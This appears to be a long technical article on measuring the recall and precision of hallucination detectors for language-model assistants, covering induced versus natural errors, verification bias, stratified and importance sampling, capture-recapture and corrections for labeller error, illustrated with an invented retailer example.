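Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. The Alice-Bob prompt usually caused somewhat more errors than realistic prompts. On one of the two question sets, Llama's error rate was 10.6% with realistic prompts and 13.9% with Alice-Bob.

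The prompts differed more in which questions the models got wrong. For any two kinds of prompt, 29% to 47% of the errors that occurred under at least one occurred under both. If both prompts caused the same number of errors, 45% to 64% of each prompt's errors would also occur under the other. A team that collects failures under a weakened prompt can therefore expect many of them to be on questions that the model answers correctly under the production prompt, and will miss some that it gets wrong under the production prompt.

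Despite this, detectors based on internal activations carried over well between prompts. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish errors from correct answers under one kind of prompt and tested it on the others. It performed within five percentage points of a probe trained on the prompt being tested. They conclude that a similar mechanism underlies the errors, whichever prompt causes them.

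This is the best evidence here that a detector can work equally well on errors from different prompts. It covers short factual answers from small models, on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly. When a retailer's assistant misreads a returns policy, the error is in reading a text rather than recalling a fact, so a probe for such errors might not transfer as well between prompts.

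Simhi and colleagues also found that between 9% and 43% of the errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. This is a problem for detectors that rely on uncertainty. One of the measures, semantic entropy, relies on agreement between repeated answers. Repeated-sampling detectors do too, so they would tend to miss the errors that semantic entropy rates as certain.

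The confident errors were also more likely to recur when the prompt changed. On one question set, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, confident errors overlapped by 13% to 27% between two prompts, compared with 4% to 10% for the same number of errors chosen at random. This suggests another reason to distrust a weakened-prompt test. If safeguards mostly prevent hesitant errors, the remaining errors in production will be confident more often than those in the test, and repeated sampling will catch fewer of them. This is a conjecture, because Simhi and colleagues didn't compare weakened prompts with production prompts. The team could check it by comparing how often repeated answers agree for hallucinations from each of its three prompts.

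### Whether the better detector stays better

A team choosing between two detectors may not need their exact recall in production, only to know which is better. But a change in the mix of errors can reverse the order. Suppose the retailer's team considers a second detector that catches 85% of obvious hallucinations and 55% of subtle ones, with the same false positive rate as the first:

| | First detector | Second detector |
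|---|---|---|
| Recall on obvious errors | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Recall on subtle errors | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Recall on the test (80% obvious) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Recall in production (20% obvious) | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The team would choose the first detector on its test score and so miss 100 more hallucinations a month. The second detector catches more when obvious errors make up less than 60% of the total. If one detector were better on both kinds, it would catch more whatever the mix. The team should therefore compare recall on each kind separately before looking at the overall score.

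Few studies report the same detectors' scores on induced and natural errors. In the HalluPeer results, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher F1 on induced errors than the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B (0.88 against 0.86), but Qwen3-32B had higher recall and a lower false positive rate on natural ones. This reversal could be due to chance, because the two detectors disagreed on only four of the 20 hallucinated reviews. If each detector had been equally likely to be right on each of those four, there would have been a one in eight chance that the same detector was right on all of them.

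The larger differences in that study had the same direction on planted and real errors, but not the same size. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B improved recall and the false positive rate on both kinds of error, but it raised recall by 24 percentage points on planted errors and by only one review on real ones. A team deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning would have overestimated the gain in recall if it had relied on the planted errors.

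The kind of hallucination can matter even more than its severity. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, two statistics had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for irrelevant answers but did far worse than guessing on incoherent ones. A third detected incoherent answers almost perfectly, so the ranking of the three depends on the mix of errors.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on answers that the model wrote freely and on ready-made answers. On the ready-made sets, the extent to which wording alone revealed whether an answer was hallucinated explained 81% of the variation in AUC, compared with 8% on the freely written sets. Methods that had looked strong without labelled training data fell to about chance. Two probes trained on labelled answers did much better, averaging an AUC of 0.88 across twelve models on HaluBench, which the preprint classes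 as freely written. So ready-made answers can make weak methods look competitive with strong ones. A weakened prompt avoids this shortcut, but not the others described earlier.

### Planted faults in software and other fields

Software engineers have faced the same question for decades. They judge a set of tests by how many faults it finds, but they don't know all the faults in a real program. So they automatically make small changes to the code, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect.

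In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this method against 357 real faults in five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They used tests written by developers and tests generated by software. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after they accounted for how much of the code each set ran. This adjustment matters because tests that run more code tend to find both more mutants and more real faults.

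The result supports using planted faults to compare sets of tests. It doesn't show that tests detect the same percentage of planted faults as of real ones, because the two detection rates can rise together while one stays well below the other. The comparison with hallucinations is also loose, because a mutant is a small change to a working program and so resembles an edited answer more than an answer from a weakened prompt. Even for software, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, considered it unclear whether methods that decide which tests to run first perform on real faults as they do on mutants.

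How engineers plant the faults can also affect the score. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. A score on hand-planted faults could therefore be too low, the opposite of the retailer's problem.

Machine translation may be a similar case. Researchers have made artificial hallucinations by corrupting good sentences and having a model reconstruct them as fluent text with a different meaning. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that these differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations, which include output fully detached from the source sentence. Such detached output may well be easier to detect than the artificial hallucinations.

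A detector may respond differently to planted and natural errors, even when the planted ones look real to people. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) generated false structures in brain scans that two experts could distinguish from ordinary reconstructions only 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the images are realistic, but a detector may use features that experts don't notice, and only a test on real failures can rule that out.

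### Which uses of the test survive

Checking that a detector is connected properly doesn't depend on the mix of errors, so the test still works for that.

The test can also reveal when a change has damaged the detector, for example if the team edits the judge's instructions and the number of obvious errors caught falls from 152 to 120 of 160. But an unchanged overall score doesn't rule out damage. If the detector caught eight more obvious errors and eight fewer subtle ones, it would still score 0.84 on the test, but its recall in production would fall from 0.51 to 0.36.

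Induced hallucinations can also be useful for training, provided the team tests the trained detector on natural ones. Results from the HalluPeer detectors and from the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on rewritten answers support this. The retailer's team cannot use either result to predict its own detector's recall.

A test on induced hallucinations can help in choosing a detector if one candidate is clearly better on every kind of error that matters. Otherwise the choice depends on how often each kind occurs in real use, which the test can't measure.

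The separate figures of 0.95 and 0.40 are more informative than the 0.84. If they hold for natural errors, recall in production must lie between them, and it will be near 0.40 in an application with mostly subtle errors. The 0.84 is not useful as an estimate of recall in production, or as a number to divide the monthly flags by.

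## Measuring recall and precision from production traffic

The weakened-prompt test can't measure the detector's recall in production, so the retailer's team has to label some live answers. As before, a hallucination is a statement that the sources don't support, and all the retailer's figures are invented. The calculations assume that every label is correct.

### Precision needs only flagged answers

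The team draws 500 of the month's 5,460 flagged answers at random and checks them. It can expect to find about 47 hallucinations. If it finds 47, the measured precision is 9.4%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 12%, and the true value is 9.3%. Multiplying 9.4% by 5,460 gives an estimate of about 513 hallucinations caught by the detector that month.

Staff have to draw the answers at random. If they start with the highest-scoring answers and stop after 500, they will probably measure a higher precision than the detector has overall.

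### Why flagged answers can't show recall

The detector caught all 47 hallucinations among these 500 answers because the team checked only answers it had flagged. Any detector measured this way would have perfect recall.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer with a scan:

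| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 others. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales the count in each group up to the group's full size. The 50 cancers the scan found become 50 × 100/75 ≈ 67, and the five it missed become 5 × 400/40 = 50. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

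The correction works only if nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. Suppose the retailer's team adds 100 unflagged answers that customers complained about, and 20 of them are hallucinated. Pooling all the labels gives a recall of 47/67, or 70%. Scaling up the complaints as if they were typical unflagged answers gives about 18,900 missed hallucinations and a recall below 3%. Neither method can recover the true recall, 51%, from complaints.

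People often overlook this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 medical studies found that 26% had it without recognising it, and another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies. A related mistake is to check the two groups differently, for example by having people check the flagged answers and a cheap model check the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes the test being evaluated look better in both groups.

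Work on language models can have the same problem. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and measures its hallucination rate in two steps. A detector called Lynx checks all 2,989 answers, then GPT-5 rechecks the ones that Lynx failed and keeps only those with contradictions or unsupported additions. The second step removes false alarms, which are common (Lynx's precision is only 0.36 to 0.57). But any hallucination that Lynx passes is counted as a sound answer. The paper describes Lynx as catching almost everything, but if its recall were 84%, the true rate would be 19% higher than the measured one, and at 51% recall it would be nearly double.

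Dividing by recall can correct for this if the recall is right. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimates hallucination rates in 30 languages this way, counting tokens:

hallucination rate = precision × flagged tokens / (recall × all tokens)

The formula is correct, but an error in recall produces an error in the result. This is why the retailer's team calculated 607 hallucinations instead of 1,000.

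### The cost of a plain random sample

The simplest way to avoid verification bias is to draw answers at random from all traffic, ignoring the detector's output. With 1,500 labels, the team can expect 15 hallucinations. If the detector flagged eight of them, the measured recall is 53%, with an interval of 27% to 79%, so the detector could be poor or fairly good.

To estimate recall to within ±*w* at 95% confidence, the team needs about

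N = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / (w² × π)

labels, where R is the recall and π is the prevalence. For a margin of ten percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.25 / (0.01 × 0.01), or about 9,600. Halving the margin would take four times as many. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the same dependence on prevalence and contrast it with accuracy, whose cost doesn't rise as positives become rarer. With the same recall, a team whose application hallucinates in 4.8% of answers could get the ten-point margin from about 2,000 labels, which may be affordable.

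A random sample can be worth the labeling effort because it gives prevalence, precision, recall and the false positive rate together, and the team can reuse it to score another detector on the same traffic. Experts in the *HalluPeer* study put in this effort when they checked 1,161 real reviews and found hallucinations in only 20.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately

The team already has 500 labels from the flagged answers, so it needs to find out how many hallucinations are among the 94,540 unflagged ones. Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and must show that they didn't miss much. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate recall by sampling both the retrieved and unretrieved documents.

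Let N₁ be the number of flagged answers, n₁ the number of those that the team labels, and h₁ the number of hallucinations it finds among them. N₀, n₀ and h₀ are the same counts for unflagged answers. Then:

- caught = N₁ × h₁/n₁
- missed = N₀ × h₀/n₀
- recall = caught / (caught + missed)

This is the same calculation as Begg and Greenes's correction, but here the team chooses the unflagged answers at random, so the assumption behind the correction holds by design.

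If the team labels 1,000 unflagged answers, it can expect to find about five hallucinations. Finding five would give an estimate of 94,540 × 5/1,000 = 473 missed hallucinations and a recall of 513/986, or 52%. Finding four would give an estimated recall of 58%, and finding six would give 48%.

The usual bell-curve approximation gives poor intervals with so few cases. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The method he recommends did so 95% of the time:

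1. For each group, describe the plausible numbers of hallucinations by a beta-binomial distribution, based on the labels and a weak prior (both of its parameters set to 0.5).
2. Draw one number at random from each distribution and compute the recall they imply.
3. Repeat this many times (Webber used 40,000 draws).
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

For 47 hallucinations in 500 flagged answers and five in 1,000 unflagged ones, this gives a range for recall of about 32% to 75%. A plain random sample of 1,500 gave 27% to 79%, so sampling the two groups separately narrowed the range only a little. The uncertainty comes mainly from the misses, because the team has still found only five.

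Labelling more unflagged answers and fewer flagged ones also narrows the interval for recall a little. Webber found that putting 20% of the labels into the retrieved documents and 80% into the rest came close to the narrowest interval in a range of cases. The retailer's best split is about 18% flagged and 82% unflagged, which would reduce the labels needed for a margin of ten points from 9,600 to roughly 6,900. Webber notes that this kind of split makes the precision estimate worse, so a team that cares about both may prefer a split closer to its original 500 and 1,000.

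The recall estimate also tends to be too high when the labels contain few misses, because finding too few misses by chance raises it more than finding too many lowers it. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 labels from each group, the true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%.

### When the sample contains no missed hallucinations

Suppose the team labels only 300 unflagged answers and finds no hallucinations. The formula gives zero misses and a recall of 100%. But if 1% of unflagged answers were hallucinated, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the team can rule out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean 945 misses among the 94,540 unflagged answers and a recall of 510/1,455, or 35%.

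At the true rate of 490 in 94,540, about one in five samples of 300 would contain no hallucinations. A bell-curve interval for recall would then shrink to 100% ± 0, wrongly implying certainty. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only the point estimate have an incentive to label fewer unretrieved documents, since finding no relevant ones makes recall look perfect.

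The bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of labels. To claim a recall of at least 80%, the retailer's team would have to check about 2,200 unflagged answers and find no hallucinations.

Cronin and Vickers show how often this matters in practice. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination. In five runs on the same population, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.75.

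The number of misses found matters more than the number of labels. Even when 60% of people had the examination, the 95% intervals contained the true AUC only 67% of the time if hardly any of those examined were missed cases.

### Using the detector's scores to find misses

The detector gives each unflagged answer a score below 0.5, and an answer at 0.45 is probably more likely to be hallucinated than one at 0.02. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged answers holds 80% of the misses. The team can use this through stratified sampling:

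1. Sort the unflagged answers by score and divide them into groups, called strata.
2. Estimate the share of hallucinated answers in each stratum, p, from earlier labels or a small pilot sample.
3. Give each stratum labels in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of answers in it. This rule is called Neyman allocation, and it minimises the variance of the estimated number of misses.
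4. Draw and label answers at random within each stratum.
5. Divide each hallucination found by the probability that the team selected that answer, and add up the results.

With 1,000 labels, the retailer's strata look like this:

| | Highest-scoring tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,454 | 85,086 |
| Missed hallucinations | 392 | 98 |
| Share hallucinated | 4.1% | 0.12% |
| N × √(p(1 − p)) | 1,885 | 2,886 |
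| Labels | 395 | 605 |
| Hallucinations the team can expect to find | 16.4 | 0.7 |
| Answers that each label represents | 24 | 141 |

Hallucinations are 36 times as common in the top stratum, but the team samples that stratum at only about six times the rate because the rule uses the square root.

Step 5 is inverse-probability weighting. If the team finds 16 hallucinations in the top stratum and one in the other, it estimates 16 × 24 + 1 × 141 = 525 misses, or a recall of 49%. Without the weights, it would scale up 17 in 1,000 and estimate about 1,600 misses, or a recall of 24%.

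*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used such weights to evaluate its own verifier. Experts audited the questions that the verifier had flagged and confirmed 59 cases of hallucination. To estimate how often the verifier accepted claims by mistake, experts also checked 100 accepted claims, including 11 that a judge had disputed and 89 drawn at random. Disputed claims were 11% of this sample but only 11 in 300 of the population it represented, so the study weighted the miss rate for disputed claims by 11/300 and the miss rate for randomly drawn claims by 289/300.

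### How much the scores can save

The variance of an estimate measures how much it would vary between repeated samples. Halving the variance is as useful as doubling the number of labels. The next table compares ways of dividing the retailer's 1,000 labels between the two strata, with the variance of a plain random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers set to 1.

| Labels in the top tenth | Labels in the rest | Relative variance of estimated misses |
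|---|---|---|
| 100 (in proportion to size) | 900 | 0.97 |
| 395 (Neyman allocation) | 605 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 100 | 1.89 |

Dividing the traffic into strata barely reduces the variance unless the team also moves labels to the top stratum. The ideal division, Neyman allocation, halves the variance, and an even split does nearly as well. Neyman allocation requires hallucination rates that the team doesn't know. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating those rates would itself take many labels. A rough guess is enough here, as long as the team doesn't put nearly all the labels into the top stratum.

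The reduction in variance depends on how well the scores rank the misses. If the top tenth held 50% of the misses instead of 80%, the best allocation would lower the variance by only a fifth.

Misses with very low scores, where the detector is confidently wrong, remain hard to count. In the example, they are a fifth of all misses but cause 60% of the variance that remains under Neyman allocation. Half of all such samples would contain no misses from the lower stratum. The 605 labels there would then all be clean, and the upper bound would be about 0.5%, or some 420 misses, when the true number is 98. The detector's scores can't help find these misses, because the scores themselves are wrong. An assistant's answer that drops one condition from an otherwise accurate return policy could easily get such a low score.

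### Importance sampling

Instead of a few strata, the team can give every answer its own probability of selection. This is importance sampling. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) sets out a version by Sawade and colleagues (2010), which estimates the F-score. Each labelled answer gets the weight p/q, where p is its probability of selection in a plain random sample and q is the probability the team actually used. For recall, the estimate is

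recall = (sum of weights of flagged hallucinated answers) / (sum of weights of all hallucinated answers).

Marchant and Rubinstein derive the best selection probabilities for a wide class of measures. For recall (R), the probability of selecting an unflagged answer is proportional to R times the square root of the chance that the answer is hallucinated. For flagged answers, 1 − R replaces R. The chance of hallucination is unknown, so the team has to substitute an estimate such as the detector's score.

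A poor substitute can badly distort the estimate. If the team gives a low-scoring answer a tiny chance of selection, then draws it and finds it is hallucinated, that one answer may count as thousands. If the team gives such answers no chance of selection, the estimate will always leave them out. A simple protection is to mix in plain random sampling. If each selection has a one-in-ten chance of being a plain random draw, no label can count more than ten times as much as it would in a plain sample.

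Adaptive methods update the probabilities as labels arrive. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), an earlier paper by Marchant and Rubinstein, did this to estimate the F-score, using strata based on scores. Their 2020 method also handles precision-recall curves and other measures. They tested it on seven datasets, mostly for matching records that describe the same product, publication or restaurant. In one dataset, where only about one pair in a thousand was a match, plain random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches.

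After 2,000 labels, the new method was best or tied for best on all but one dataset. It was little better than ordinary importance sampling when the classifier's scores were accurate, and the simpler designs were competitive when positives were less rare. The retailer's rate of one in 100 lies between these cases. Adaptive sampling requires labellers to work in many small batches, which may not suit a team that sends a file to an outside company once a month.

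For that situation, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine strata with importance sampling inside each stratum and choose all the answers to label at once. They estimate a classifier's overall error rate, a problem similar to estimating the share of misses among unflagged answers. For a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of 0.99%, their method needed 100 labels to match roughly 900 random ones. The retailer may see a smaller reduction in labels, because a digit classifier's confidence may be a far better guide to its errors than a hallucination detector's score.

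In their other results, ordinary importance sampling was slightly worse than random sampling on a small breast-cancer dataset, with a relative efficiency of 0.92, because the scores were a poor guide. Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65 there, but lowered it from 3.44 to 2.20 on another dataset of digits.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. A model labels all the traffic, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model is. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) applied the idea to search engines. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for language models used as judges:

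estimated rate = model's rate on all answers − average of (model's label − human label) on the sample

Labels are 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the model is, as long as the people label their sample correctly and it comes from the same traffic. The team can't use its 400 weakened-prompt answers as this sample, because the judge's errors on them may differ from its errors in production.

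An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the team uses its own detector as the model and labels 1,500 random answers. The detector flags 5.46% of traffic. In the sample, it raises about 74 false alarms and misses about seven hallucinations, so the estimated prevalence is 5.46% − (74 − 7)/1,500, or 0.99%. This estimate is almost exactly right, but its variance is more than five times that of simply counting the hallucinations in the sample. The detector raises far more false alarms than there are hallucinations, so its labels add more noise than information. Shrinking the detector's contribution by the best possible factor would improve on the simple count by only 4%.

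A more accurate judge would change this. Running one with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate on all 100,000 answers would lower the variance by about two thirds. A team with such a judge might also want to use it as the detector. If it doesn't, the reason is usually cost or speed, and the team may still be able to afford a monthly run on a large sample of traffic.

Recall is the rate of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged divided by the rate of all hallucinated answers, so the team has to estimate both rates. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops the method for classifiers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than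 half.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two inspectors who look for the same defects. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found.

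Two detectors could take the inspectors' place. If A and B are the numbers of hallucinations they catch and M is the number that both catch, then:

- estimated total = A × B / M
- estimated recall of the first detector = M / B

Capture-recapture saves the team from searching the unflagged answers. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists the method's usual assumptions. Some are easy to meet when both detectors score the same month of answers, because no answers enter or leave the set and the team can match answers exactly between detectors. The team also has to remove false alarms by checking the answers that either detector flagged (up to about 10,000), or a sample of them.

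The assumptions that are hard to meet are that the detectors catch hallucinations independently and that at least one of them is equally likely to catch any hallucination. The retailer's first detector and the second one considered earlier, which catches 610 of the 1,000 hallucinations, are both better at catching obvious errors than subtle ones. Even if they are independent within each group, they overlap more than the formula assumes. Both would catch about 338 of the same hallucinations, and the first detector's estimated recall would be 338/610, or 55%, instead of 51%.

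Real detectors are likely to share more than that. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a source-based hallucination detector does. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By the formula

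effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Differences in difficulty explained little of this. Kohli measured errors of every kind, not just missed hallucinations, so the figure may not carry over exactly. But if the retailer's two detectors had a correlation of 0.39 in what they catch, they would share about 406 hallucinations, and the first detector's estimated recall would be 67%. Webber calls the independence assumption unrealistic for document searches, for which other researchers had proposed this method.

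The team can guarantee independence by replacing the second detector with a random sample, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes for disease registries. The estimated recall is then the share of hallucinations in the random sample that the detector flagged, the same 8 out of 15 as before. The team no longer has to assume independence, but it loses the saving from using a second detector.

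A second detector is still useful if the two aren't independent, because every hallucination that it catches and the first one misses is a proven miss. With the correlated detectors, there would be 204 of these, so the first detector's recall could be at most 510/714, or 0.71. That upper bound would be enough to reject the 0.84 from the weakened-prompt test, though the actual recall could be lower.

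The second detector's flags can also define strata. Webber suggests using the overlaps between several searches this way, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's correction to three screening tests. The retailer's team would sample more heavily from answers that only the second detector flagged, but still include some that neither flagged. If these strata replaced those based on the first detector's scores, the best allocation of 1,000 labels would lower the variance of the estimated misses by about a third if the detectors are independent within each kind of error, and by about a fifth with the correlation of 0.39. These strata reduce the variance less than the score strata did in the example, but sampling from them can find some of the misses to which the first detector gave very low scores.

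## Errors in the reference labels

The estimates in the previous section assumed that every label was correct. But labellers, whether people or models, miss some hallucinations and mark some sound answers as hallucinated. A few such errors do little harm in a balanced test. Hallucinations are rare in live traffic, though, so even a careful labeller, like a detector, can mark more sound answers than real hallucinations as hallucinated.

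As before, a hallucination is an unsupported statement unless a study defines it otherwise. The retailer's figures are invented. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that a labeller marks as hallucinated, and the false positive rate is the share of sound answers that the labeller marks the same way.

### Why most of the marks are wrong

Suppose a labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table shows what happens when this labeller labels the weakened-prompt test and a month of live traffic. The last row assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the labeller's.

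| | Weakened-prompt test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers marked | 180 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Sound answers marked | 4 of 200 | 1,980 of 99,000 |
| All marks | 184 (46%) | 2,880 (2.88%) |
| Share of marks that are wrong | 2% | 69% |
| Detector's true recall | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Recall measured against these labels | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The labeller has the same error rates in both columns. As with the detector's precision, the false positive rate matters most. Halving that rate would lower the share of wrong marks to 52%, while perfect sensitivity would lower it only to 66%.

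Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how many views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such posts, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompt mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

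### What happens to the detector's score

Let *u* be the share of marks that are wrong, *R* the detector's true recall, and *q* the share of the labeller's false positives that the detector also flags. If the labeller's misses are unrelated to the detector's, then:

measured recall = (1 − u) × R + u × q

If the errors on sound answers are independent too, *q* equals the detector's ordinary false positive rate, 0.05. The detector then flags 459 of the 900 answers correctly marked as hallucinations and 99 of the 1,980 wrongly marked ones. Measured recall is 558/2,880, or 0.19, so the team would conclude that the detector misses about four in five hallucinations.

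Suppose the labeller and the detector tend to wrongly mark the same sound answers, and the detector flags 60% of the labeller's false positives. The detector then flags 1,647 of the answers the labeller marked (459 hallucinations and 1,188 sound answers), and measured recall is 0.57. This is close to the true recall of 0.51 only by accident, since most of the apparent hallucinations it catches are sound answers. Measured precision would be 30%, more than three times the true 9.3%.

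Neither score is very useful for tracking improvement. If the detector's true recall rose by ten percentage points, its measured recall would rise by only three points. If the detector instead flagged another 10% of the labeller's false positives, measured recall would rise by seven points.

### Judges that share the detector's mistakes

A team that can't afford many human labels may use a strong language model to label the traffic. If the detector is a smaller model from the same family, both were probably trained on similar data and may interpret instructions similarly. For example, both might flag "keep your receipt" as a hallucination even if the team's definition allows such advice.

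*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8, after allowing for other characteristics of the models.

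Choosing a judge from another company is sensible but not enough, because more accurate models had more correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem across different kinds of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

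Adding more judges doesn't solve this either, as Kohli found with nine judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share.

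None of these studies measured what share of a judge's false positives a hallucination detector also flags, so the 60% above is an assumption. The retailer's team can measure its own figure by having people check a random sample of the answers its judge flags as hallucinations.

Even a judge with a high published score may be unsuitable for this work. OpenAI's *Building an LLM-as-a-judge evaluation to detect hallucinations with Braintrust* has GPT-4o make up answers to questions about passages it can't see, then judge them against the correct answers. The best judging prompt scores 98%. Nobody checked the 270 answers by hand, so some of the remaining 2% could be answers that GPT-4o got right by chance. More importantly, the test includes no answers meant to be correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%, and the test can't measure the false positive rate, which matters most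 in live traffic.

### Correcting the measured prevalence

If the team knows the labeller's error rates, it can remove their effect from the measured prevalence. Let *m* be the share of answers that the labeller marks, *s* the labeller's sensitivity, *f* the labeller's false positive rate and *π* the true prevalence. The marks come from hallucinated and sound answers:

m = sπ + f(1 − π)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives m − f = (s − f)π, and so:

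π = (m − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the retailer, it gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, which is the true prevalence.

In practice, the team has to estimate *f*, and the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. With *m* at 2.88% and *s* at 90%, the result depends heavily on *f*:

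| Labeller's false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.11% |
| 1.5% | 1.56% |
| 2.0% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.43% |
| 3.0% | −0.14% |

An error in sensitivity matters far less. If *s* were really 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 1.13%.

Suppose experts check 500 sound answers and find that the labeller wrongly marked ten as hallucinations. The 95% interval for *f* runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, so the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 2.2%. To estimate prevalence to within a quarter of a percentage point, the experts would have to check about 15,000 sound answers. They would need to check only about 6,000 answers if they ignored the labeller and counted hallucinations in a random sample.

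Dobi and colleagues make a similar point about needing many checked negatives. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about 10% of the measured prevalence. The retailer's labeller is far over that limit, at 69%.

The correction fails completely if the labeller never marks anything, because there is nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's quality scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed those too.

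### Newer methods for model judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models used as judges. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the share of answers it marks. In tests on human votes between chatbot answers, their 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

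They also asked when the correction is better than estimating the rate directly from the same human labels. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on those chatbot votes, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their variance formula, at the retailer's 1% prevalence, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.7% for the correction to be better.

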